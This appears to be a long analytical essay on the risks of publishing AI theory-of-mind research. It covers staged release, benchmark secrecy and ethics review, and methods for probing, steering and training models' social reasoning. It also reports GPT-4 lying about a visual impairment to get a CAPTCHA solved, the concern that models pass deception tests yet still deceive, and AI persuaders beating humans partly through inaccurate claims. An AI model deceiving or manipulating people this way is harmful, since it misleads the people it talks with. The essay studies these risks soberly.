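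They suggested starting with a private draft if the work could make models much more capable, and publishing widely if it couldn't. They expected probes to carry less risk than a basic insight into how networks learn, because probes detect things and don't usually lead to a new architecture. They saw very little risk in publishing another example of a known mechanism. By this reasoning, a probe for Sally's belief would be among the safer theory of mind results to publish. A method that reliably strengthened a model's grasp of other people's beliefs would need more care.

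Authors can't always control who reads their work, though. The same two researchers noted that some of Neel Nanda's forum research reached many academics after a thread about it spread on Twitter. Readers of a private draft can also pass it on, since only trust prevents them.

Researchers also publish to advance their careers, since they need credit for discovering something first. Wasil and colleagues propose that laboratories store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date of each submission. A researcher who kept a result secret could prove years later that she had it before a rival published. Wasil and colleagues also want laboratories to set up review boards that include safety and security staff, and to complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing.

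### The staged release of GPT-2

Researchers can also release a result in parts. The best-known case is GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about the model and released the weights of its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it gave several universities access so that they could study misuse and detection.

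The delay didn't keep others from building the model. In August 2019 two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the largest model. They worked from OpenAI's paper and estimated that repeating the training would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, so withholding the weights only stopped people without that much money or the necessary skill. Another student, Connor Leahy, had planned to release a copy that summer but decided not to, partly because of conversations with OpenAI. His copy was weaker than the original, but his decision shows that a company's example can influence people it has no power over.

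When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. This one case can't show whether the delay helped. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may have written too poorly to be much use to a fraudster, in which case OpenAI could have released it in February without harm.

OpenAI justified the staged release of GPT-2 by the risk of misuse, but withholding weights later became an ordinary way to sell software. In 2020 the company offered GPT-3 only through an online service, where it could monitor customers, block abuse and charge for use. It didn't release another language model with open weights until gpt-oss in 2025.

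### Keeping tests out of training data

Researchers who build a benchmark can publish the scores and a few sample questions but keep the other questions private. This protects the test and also denies developers a training set. A team with 1,000 false-belief stories, for example, could release ten and run other people's models on the 990 it keeps private.

Keeping benchmark questions hidden works only if they stay hidden. Epoch AI kept most of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, private. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a separate set that Epoch withheld. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material it could access. There is no public evidence that it broke this agreement, but competitors and readers had to trust it.

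Private questions are also harder to check. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public. If the answer key for a private false-belief story is wrong, only the benchmark's owners can notice.

Authors who publish a whole benchmark can add a marker string, often called a canary, to every file. The canary is a long random code that appears almost nowhere else, so developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the code, it was probably trained on marked files.

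A marker string keeps test questions out of training data only if developers are willing and able to filter for it, and it fails when someone copies the questions to another website without the string. It also does nothing to stop someone who wants to train on the questions. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers released in 2022, carries a marker string, but OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training data. OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its results.

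Tests for dangerous behaviour raise the same problem. If researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests, and the models may still deceive people in other ways. The two researchers who described the four audiences recommended holding back some tests.

### What authors write in impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS became the first large machine learning conference to require a statement of broader impact in every paper. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements. These covered privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, but varied widely in how specific and how certain they were. Some also included recommendations for reducing harm.

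Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues then collected the statements from all of that year's papers, nearly 1,900. They compared how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits across different subjects, countries and types of institution. They concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what they wrote. By then NeurIPS had replaced the compulsory statement with its checklist.

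These studies cover what authors wrote when they had to include a statement, but not whether anyone dropped an experiment or withheld code as a result. Even a thoughtful statement doesn't make a paper's method any harder to use. The requirement may still have changed how some researchers choose projects, but testing this would mean comparing them with similar researchers who never had to write a statement.

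Another problem with measuring the effect of a single paper is that harm and benefit often come from many papers together, as NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* acknowledge.

### How often ethics review stops a paper

The ACL keeps better records than most organisers. The figures below come from its Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, which is mainly meant to help future chairs estimate their workload. They cover only the conferences since 2021 for which the data is complete and consistent.

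| Conference | Papers flagged | Ethics reviews | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

In all, these conferences rejected 18 of the 611 papers that went through ethics review, or about 3 per cent. Changes are more common than rejections. At ACL 2025, for example, reviewers found no real issue in 24 papers and minor issues in 68, while 36 had to meet conditions. The 51 conditional acceptances at ACL 2024 are less informative because they cover both minor and major issues.

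Review may be useful even when few papers are rejected, because reviewers may have fixed most problems and the rules may have discouraged people from submitting the worst papers. Much of the published guidance concerns consent, privacy and the pay of people who label data. At ACL-IJCNLP 2021, 110 of the 195 papers raised issues so common that the chairs answered them with standard text. The figures also don't separate problems by type, so a conference that rejected ten papers for mistreating human subjects would look the same in the table as one that rejected ten for making a model better at fraud.

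### How long a secret lasts

Independent rediscovery limits what withholding can achieve. GPT-2's largest version stayed exclusive to OpenAI and its partners for about six months. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights and a paper explaining the training. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice president of research, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

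DeepSeek, like everyone else, already knew from OpenAI's announcement that this kind of training worked, and that performance improved with more training and more computing time per answer. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld the data and released the idea. If OpenAI had wanted to delay the method for safety's sake, it would have had to say much less about the model, which would have made the model very hard to sell.

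These cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because rediscoveries usually become public, while outsiders don't know about the methods that stay secret. Many well-funded people also wanted to build models like GPT-2 and o1. A method for choosing which of a victim's beliefs to maintain might attract fewer legitimate researchers, and so stay private for longer.

Even a delay of four to six months can be useful if somebody uses the time to prepare. For example, a bank that learned privately of a new kind of scam could change its procedures in that time. If nobody tells the bank, withholding the method only postpones the harm.

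### The price of holding back

Secrecy deprives the public of outside scrutiny. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The article also suggested that outside experts might have caught the flattery problem in GPT-4o, which OpenAI's own tests missed. That is plausible, but they would have needed early access to the model, not just a longer report.

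Publishing too little detail can have much the same effect. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who couldn't tell from OpenAI's published tests whether o1-preview met the company's definition of high biological risk, and who wasn't sure OpenAI could tell either.

Confidential drafts also usually don't reach newcomers, as the two researchers who described the four audiences acknowledged. A student in Nairobi who knows nobody at the large laboratories may spend a year on a question that a privately shared document already answered. Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, so a norm against publishing harms them more than it harms company employees, whose salaries don't depend on papers.

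Wasil and colleagues expect that restricting information could reduce the pressure on leading companies to race, because fewer competitors would be close behind. They admit this depends on the leaders being fairly responsible. If they aren't, secrecy protects irresponsible companies and makes them harder to challenge. Any company that is ahead would also benefit from others accepting this argument.

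They argue more convincingly that nobody can take back a published method, whereas a laboratory that withholds one can still release it later. In practice, though, a company has little reason to reconsider once it has withheld a paper. It could commit in advance to doing so by recording whether it withheld each paper for safety or competitive reasons, setting a date to review the decision, and letting an outside evaluator see the records.

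## Which theory-of-mind studies describe models, and which improve them?

Researchers publish most work on theory of mind openly, often with code, so anyone can follow it from the first tests to the methods that raise scores. Some studies only ask a model questions, while others read its activations, change them, or train the model on the answers. Studies that describe models and studies that improve them often start from the same mistake, since a wrong answer to the marble story can be evidence about the model or a reason to fix it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers, similarly observe that cognitive scientists use biases to learn how the mind is built, while engineers treat them as errors to correct.

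### Tests borrowed from psychology

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, opened the debate in 2023 by reporting that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of his false-belief tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) equates that score with the level of a nine-year-old. OpenAI hadn't trained the model for such tasks, and Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. The version he published in 2024 used a stricter test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each task came in eight versions, some with true beliefs instead of false ones, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

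James Strachan and colleagues (2024) used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony. It struggled to recognise a faux pas, apparently because it avoided giving a definite answer about what a speaker had known, even when it had worked out the likely one. So a poor score may reflect caution in answering, and a different question might have elicited the ability.

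Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) tested how many nested mental states a model can track in a story. "Lily thinks that Lin is cool" contains one, and "Adu believes that Lily thinks that Lin is cool" contains two. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level on such higher-order questions.

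Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already shown in 2023 how fragile such success could be. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if she believed the label. He found many such changes that looked trivial to people but made the model fail. His paper is a real example of the glass-box weakness report described earlier.

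Developers may well have fixed the weakness by 2026. De Haan and colleagues wrote new altered tasks, because Ullman's are public and newer models may have trained on them. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models such as GPT-5, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. The reasoning models coped consistently better with altered stories and reworded prompts. De Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably but haven't acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. If they are right, general training for mathematics and programming also elicited better social reasoning.

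More reasoning doesn't always help, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks tended to fall as chains of thought grew longer. Pushing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason harder made them perform worse, and nobody yet knows why. The two results needn't conflict, because a model may benefit from some reasoning but abandon a correct answer if it continues.

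The same textbook concludes that leading models now match people on several tests, but that altered tests undermined Kosinski's original claim of spontaneous emergence. That seems fair, though most of the evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier. All these studies describe models without changing them, and they mainly release questions and answers.

### Knowing what someone wants, and acting on it

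Nearly all the tests so far measure *literal* theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what others believe or will do. In 2024, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished this from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. In their rock-paper-scissors example, someone who notices that an opponent always plays rock will play paper, but a language model may predict rock correctly and then play scissors.

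Other experiments have found the same gap. In a game where two players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred outcome, GPT-4 could state this solution when asked but did not follow it during play. Decrypto, a 2025 benchmark, has models give and interpret clues in a multiplayer word-guessing game. The Decrypto paper reports that language models did worse than both people and a simple program based on word associations, and that models trained to reason did worse than older models that were not.

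A tutor and a fraudster's assistant both need functional theory of mind. Recognising that a pupil adds the denominators of two fractions, for example, is useless if the tutor's next explanation ignores the mistake. A method that raises only questionnaire scores may therefore do little for either of them, while one that helps a model act on what it recognises could change how the model treats people even if its questionnaire score stays the same.

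### Reading beliefs and moving them

A model can answer correctly by keeping track of a belief or by relying on a pattern in the wording. Researchers therefore use probes to look for the belief in the model's activations, and steering to check whether the model uses it. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may learn to solve the task on its own.

Wentao Zhu and colleagues used both methods in 2024. They gave short stories to open models with about seven billion parameters and trained linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the models' activations. The probes could recover what a character believed separately from what was true. They then pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found, and the models' answers changed markedly.

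Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues, also in 2024, probed models of different sizes and found that larger models, and especially fine-tuned ones, represented other people's beliefs more clearly. They didn't need the probes for steering. Instead they used *contrastive activation addition*, which takes pairs of texts that differ only in whether the answer is right and works out how the activations differ. In its simplest form, the steering direction v at a given layer is the average difference over N pairs, and the researchers add a multiple of it to the activations h when the model reads a new story:

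v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ(right answer) − hᵢ(wrong answer))

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) reports that steering often raised accuracy on belief questions by more than ten percentage points. The method needs no training run, and anyone with the model's weights and a few hundred example pairs can repeat it.

Two studies from 2025 examine more closely how models perform theory-of-mind tasks, without improving their scores. Yuheng Wu and colleagues looked for the weights on which theory of mind depends most. Disturbing as few as 0.001 per cent of a model's weights, or 70,000 in a model of seven billion, made it clearly worse at theory-of-mind tasks. It also got worse at locating information in a text and at understanding language generally, so these weights are not specific to social reasoning. Readers could use the finding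 to impair a model's theory of mind, but they would impair these other abilities too.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-3-70B keeps track of who believes what. In their stories, two characters each change an object, and sometimes one watches the other. The model labels each character, object and state by position ("first", "second"), and later uses attention to retrieve the state whose labels match the question. When a story says one character can see the other, the model adds a link that lets it retrieve what the watcher saw. The team confirmed the mechanism by swapping activations between stories and checking that the answers changed as predicted. Nobody has yet published a better model based on this finding, but the induction heads paper didn't offer an improvement when it first appeared either.

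Researchers still have much less evidence about models' activations than about their behaviour. Studying activations requires access to the weights, so most of the evidence comes from small models and simple stories.

### Steering Gemma to find out why steering works

Ivan Chulo and Ananya Joshi, of Johns Hopkins University, wanted to explain improvements like Bortoletto's. They steered Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. The model must say which milk Noor believes is in the jug. Chulo and Joshi built the steering direction from 752 such examples, each with a right and a wrong answer, and tested it on 1,000 false-belief stories.

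Steering raised accuracy from 32.5 to 46.7 per cent, which is still a weak result because each question had only two options and guessing would score about 50 per cent. The unsteered model usually chose the answer that matched reality, and reversing all its answers would have raised accuracy to 67.5 per cent. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong. The steering examples and the test stories came from the same part of BigToM, and Chulo and Joshi don't explain how, or whether, they kept them separate.

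To find out what had changed inside the model, Chulo and Joshi trained 45 probes for "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion, on 31,500 short texts that Gemma itself had written. In the steered model, the emotion probes fired in more layers, while the probes for questioning and for finding a single best solution fired in fewer. They conclude that emotional processing, more than analysis, mediates theory of mind in language models.

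The experiment doesn't support that conclusion very well. Steering changed the answers and the probe readings together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. Suppressing the emotional activity while steering, and checking whether the improvement disappeared, would have tested the causal link. The reported effect sizes also vary, with emotion perception rising by 2.23 layers in the abstract and 1.73 in the results.

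The study is a clear example of a steering experiment that has to improve a model to explain it. The improved model would be of little use, since it still got most of the questions wrong. But the method and a sample of the steering data are public, so a reader could try the same steering on a stronger model.

### CoSToM, from map to training

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) aimed from the outset to improve models, and used interpretability to decide where to intervene. They started from the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, which their opening example illustrates. Two campers are dividing food, water and firewood. A model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood, but offers water when told only to continue the negotiation. If the prompt asks it to consider the partner's wishes, it makes a sensible offer.

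The study used Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two collections of dialogues. NegotiationToM contains camping negotiations like this one, and PersuasiveToM contains conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Labels record what each speaker believes, desires and intends.

To locate this information, they gave the dialogue to one copy of the model and inserted its activations from a single layer into a second copy, which had to answer a question about a speaker's mental state without seeing the dialogue. They repeated this layer by layer to find where the answer was recoverable. In Llama-3, the second copy correctly reported the first negotiator's desires 40.8 per cent of the time from layer 2, but only 8.4 per cent from layer 15 and 2.4 per cent from layer 24. Accuracy on intentions reached only about 15 per cent, even in the best layers.

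Li and colleagues infer that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers and lose them in later ones. The simple probes they trained also found the most usable information in the early layers. The decline in later layers may still partly reflect the method, because the second copy might be unable to read late activations even if they contain the information in another form.

They then turned the arrangement into a training method. The second copy stays fixed and answers a question q about the dialogue. The loss measures how much probability it gives to the correct label y′:

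L = −log P(y′ | h, q)

Here h is the activations that the first copy passes on. Training propagates this loss back through the fixed second copy into the first, and adjusts only the layers up to the point where the activations leave. Li and colleagues add small sets of trainable weights, called LoRA adapters, to those layers and leave the original weights unchanged. They call this steering, although it involves training, unlike the methods above. The early layers learn to produce activations from which the second copy can identify the right mental state.

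Afterwards, the second copy recovered the first negotiator's desires from layer 24 in 51.5 per cent of cases, up from 2.4 per cent. Accuracy for the persuader's desires at layer 2 rose from 51.0 to 99.2 per cent.

The last step was to test whether the model also wrote better replies. The trained copy read a dialogue, and the fixed copy, instructed to negotiate or persuade, used the trained copy's activations to write the next reply. Three graduate students and two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.1, rated replies to 100 negotiation dialogues and 200 persuasion dialogues. The table gives the students' ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each reply advanced the negotiation or persuasion. The middle column shows the best competing method, which trains adapters in the same early layers and throughout the second copy.

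| Task and model | Without training | Wider training | CoSToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, Llama-3 | 0.460 | 0.560 | 0.595 |
| Negotiation, Qwen2.5 | 0.450 | 0.515 | 0.680 |
| Persuasion, Llama-3 | 0.310 | 0.670 | 0.740 |
| Persuasion, Qwen2.5 | 0.305 | 0.660 | 0.795 |

Ratings for theory of mind rose more sharply. For Qwen2.5 in persuasion, they went from 0.145 without training to 0.760 with CoSToM. But under the scoring guide, only replies with explicit mental-state language such as "you believe" can get the top mark, and in negotiation a reply with no psychological phrasing gets zero. A negotiator who silently worked out what her partner wanted and offered it would score badly. Part of the gain may therefore be a change of style, although the better strategy ratings suggest that style doesn't explain all of it.

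CoSToM and wider training score about the same in some comparisons. When GPT-5.1 judged the Llama-3 negotiations, for example, wider training scored 0.576 for strategy and CoSToM scored 0.571. All the judges rated single replies, so the results don't show whether the trained model would have reached a better deal by the end of a conversation. Li and colleagues released their code.

### A sentence that improves the answers

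Prompting can improve a model's theory of mind without access to its weights. The usual approach is perspective-taking, which SimToM introduced. The model first rewrites the story without the events the character doesn't know about, then answers the question from the shortened version. For the marble story, it would delete the part where Anne moves the marble and then say where the marble is in what remains.

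Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, noticed that models often make mistakes when they cut a story down to the events a character knows about. In a sample of 50 questions, GPT-3.5 with SimToM kept events that the character didn't know about in 18 per cent of cases, and wrongly removed known events in 30 per cent. In a preliminary experiment, Jeon and Lee instead left the story whole and inserted a remark such as "Liam does not know that" before each event that a character had missed. Accuracy rose substantially on false-belief questions and didn't fall on true-belief questions. This was a finding about existing models, which could disregard what a character had missed if the text made the character's ignorance explicit.

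PICTURE gets the model to write those remarks itself. The first prompt contains a question about which events the character does and doesn't know about, and an instruction to think step by step. A second prompt then extracts the answer. This method closely resembles the imaginary researcher's extra sentence about what each character saw, and it works. The table shows accuracy on false-belief questions in BigToM and in FANToM, a benchmark of group conversations in which one speaker leaves and comes back.

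| Model | BigToM: plain question | BigToM: SimToM | BigToM: PICTURE | FANToM: plain question | FANToM: SimToM | FANToM: PICTURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.1 | 70.4 | 86.0 | 10.8 | 27.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 52.5 | 79.6 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3 | 74.3 | 95.0 | 28.7 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 75.8 | 67.8 | 93.1 | 20.2 | 60.6 | 62.8 |

Across four models and three benchmarks in the main experiments, PICTURE beat the best earlier prompt by an average of 7.3 points. SimToM made Gemma3-12B worse on BigToM, so a prompt that helps one model may harm another.

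The exact wording of the instruction hardly matters. Six versions gave GPT-3.5 scores between 82.3 and 83.5 per cent on ToMi, a benchmark of simple stories about moved objects. Even an instruction to completely ignore what the character thinks gave 76.7 per cent, compared with 64.6 for a plain question, so some of the benefit seems to come from just drawing attention to the character's view. Jeon and Lee released their code, but someone who had read only the abstract could write a prompt that works nearly as well.

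### Training on the answers

Melanie Sclar and colleagues released the program ExploreToM and its data in 2024. It searches for combinations of events that are hard for models, such as people leaving rooms, objects moving and one person secretly watching another, and has a language model turn them into stories. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did very badly on these stories. Because the program works out the correct answers, it can produce as many solved examples as a developer wants. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on them improved its accuracy on the ToMi benchmark by 27 points.

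Other researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a simple program checks the answer against the key. Yi-Long Lu and colleagues report in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) that a model with seven billion weights scored 84.5 per cent on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of higher-order beliefs, compared with 69.0 for GPT-4o. They had trained it on questions with up to three levels of belief, but it could also answer questions with four. Their smallest model, with half a billion weights, improved from 23.8 to 85.8 per cent on the deepest questions. Mathematics scores stayed the same, so by this measure the training improved a specific ability without advancing AI in general.

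Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, give a reason to doubt such results. When they trained a model on Hi-ToM, it did better on questions with three or four nested beliefs than on simpler ones, although more nesting should make a question harder. They found that a single rule gives the right answer to 95 per cent of the benchmark's questions, and to 99 per cent of the harder ones. If the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the answer is almost always where the beans were when Nathan left the room, whatever Emma and Jack saw. A very small model could learn this rule, which may explain the result Lu and colleagues obtained with theirs.

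Zhong and colleagues developed a way to look for such shortcuts. They ask a language model to propose rules that avoid reasoning about minds, and then score each rule h on questions it hasn't seen. A rule counts as a shortcut if

A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2

where A(h) is the rule's accuracy and A₀ is what one would get by guessing or by always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. With two equally common answers, a rule needs 70 per cent. They also check whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, give the answer away. Four of eight popular datasets failed the audit: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. Zhong and colleagues consider these datasets acceptable for testing and object only to training on them. That seems generous, given that a rule with no theory of mind can nearly complete one of them.

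They trained on four datasets that passed. During reinforcement learning, the model received one point for giving its reasoning and answer in the right format and another for the right answer. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories that also covers characters' attitudes, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights scored 46.4 per cent before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised this to 83.1 per cent, and reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised it to 89.1. Reinforcement learning without the reasoning reached only 78.7 per cent, so the model seems to have needed both reinforcement learning and written reasoning. On two benchmarks that combine text with video, training with both gave an average score of 82.2 per cent, against 74.8 for fine-tuning. The code is public.

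### From locating to improving

Most of these teams made a finding and applied it in the same paper, often using the same component for both. Zhu and colleagues steered the model along the directions their probes had found. Li and colleagues used the second copy of the model to read mental states, then to train the first copy. Sclar and colleagues used the same program to generate the hard test and the training set. Jeon and Lee inserted remarks by hand, then replaced them with remarks the model wrote. Chulo and Joshi instead started with a method for improving the model and then tried to explain it.

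A short step doesn't guarantee a large improvement in the ability itself. Gains on one benchmark may come from a rule that works only there, so results on other tests are better evidence.

| Work | Where else the method was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Other kinds of question about similar stories | The steering directions still had an effect |
| Chulo and Joshi | Nowhere else | Unknown |
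| Li and colleagues | Writing replies, in the same two collections of dialogues | Better ratings for most replies |
| Jeon and Lee | Three further benchmarks | Large gains for object locations, small ones for attitudes and intentions |
| ExploreToM fine-tuning | ToMi and Hi-ToM | 27 points higher on ToMi, 6 to 10 points lower on Hi-ToM |
| Zhong and colleagues, on datasets that passed | Datasets not used in that training run | Improvement, by their account |

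PICTURE reminds a model what a character has missed, so its uneven results make sense. On OpenToM's simplest questions about where a character thinks an object is, GPT-3.5 scored 85.4 with PICTURE and 63.3 with the next best prompt. The lead was under three points on questions about attitudes, and about two on questions about intentions in ToMBench, a broader benchmark. For beliefs nested four deep, PICTURE raised the score only to 32.7 per cent. The method therefore improves one part of theory of mind, but it works on seven models without changing any of them.

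The two results for ExploreToM come from different teams and different models. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on its data. The models' scores on ExploreToM rose above 93 per cent, but their scores on Hi-ToM fell. The seven-billion-parameter model dropped from 43.6 to about 35 per cent on Hi-ToM, whichever training method they used. Hi-ToM is a flawed test, but a model that had learned to follow nested beliefs should still have improved on it. ToMi is much more similar to ExploreToM, since both are largely about people who move objects while others are out of the room, and it also failed the audit. The 27-point gain on ToMi is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement.

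*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches a similarly negative conclusion about reinforcement learning in small models. Zhong and colleagues are more optimistic, provided that the data contain no shortcuts, and report that their method generalizes to datasets the model hasn't trained on. Differences in data may largely explain the disagreement, because the earlier study trained on ExploreToM, FANToM and Hi-ToM, all of which later failed the audit. If so, publishing a clean training set could improve models more than publishing another training method, and the audit that finds the shortcuts, though descriptive, makes later enhancement work more effective.

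The least certain question is whether these improvements transfer to real conversation. CoSToM comes closest to testing this, but the model's replies continued recorded dialogues, and no partner responded to them.

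## Would better theory of mind make language models more harmful?

People worry about publishing theory-of-mind research because they expect a model that understands others better to be better at manipulating them. This could be wrong. A salesman can sell plenty of cars by reading the same leaflet to every customer. If models also persuade people without tailoring the message to each person, improving their theory of mind would add little to the danger.

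### Which harms need theory of mind?

Nguyen and Street (2024, *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*) describe most of the harms people fear. The table separates what a model could do without theory of mind from what theory of mind would add.

| Proposed harm | How it could happen without theory of mind | What theory of mind would add |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Flattery, false urgency or a flood of claims that works on most people | Choosing what would move this particular person |
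| Deception | Misleading statements that training happened to reward | Aiming at a specific false belief and maintaining it |
| Inferring private traits | Statistical links between wording and age, gender or education | Inferring beliefs, wishes and weaknesses |
| Exploiting other AI agents | Trying many inputs until one works | Anticipating the other agent's offers and bluffs |

Only deception arguably requires theory of mind, and whether it does depends on how deception is defined. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats deception as involving an intention to cause a false belief, which requires some grasp of what the other person believes. But a model can also mislead people without intending to, and cause them the same financial losses. Street's example of deception is GPT-4 telling a person that it had a visual impairment so that the person would solve a CAPTCHA for it.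 The model may have predicted that the person would believe this excuse, or it may have produced the excuse because people who ask for such help often give that reason.

Models can already infer private traits. Nguyen cites research in which models inferred writers' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from anonymised text. In another study, probes for such traits were about 80 per cent accurate on average in real conversations, and accuracy rose as the conversations went on. None of these traits is a mental state, so inferring them doesn't need theory of mind.

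There is some evidence that theory of mind helps agents exploit others. Street describes simulated negotiations in which agents that could track more levels of nested mental states scored higher, up to five levels. However, these were simple agents in a game, not language models.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The best evidence on manipulation comes from research on political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions.

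They also tested personalisation in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuned it on conversations labelled with that information and nine other facts about each person, or used the same information to train a reward model. The reward model is a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The system writes at least twelve possible replies and sends the one predicted to shift the person's opinion most.

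| Change | Average gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

Personalisation never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers used. They compared the instruction to use facts with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking questions and listening, both did worse than the basic instruction. Both strategies depend on attention to the listener, so one would expect them to do better if understanding the listener were the main source of persuasion, although the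 models may have carried them out badly.

The number of factual claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. The claims didn't have to be accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. However, telling another model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims.

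These results weaken the link between theory of mind and political persuasion, since a model that recites many facts mainly needs knowledge of the subject. But the reward model's effect is harder to explain this way. The reward model predicts how a listener's opinion will change, which is a narrow form of theory of mind, and it made open models clearly more persuasive, by 2.32 points. Those models also made 1.15 more claims per conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This rough calculation suggests that the reward model had also learned something else about what persuades people.

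### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The table shows how many points further the AI systems moved people's opinions than the humans did.

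| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The team then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1 points, on a slightly different estimate that compares each group only with the AI in the same experiment.

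The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Under these limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37.

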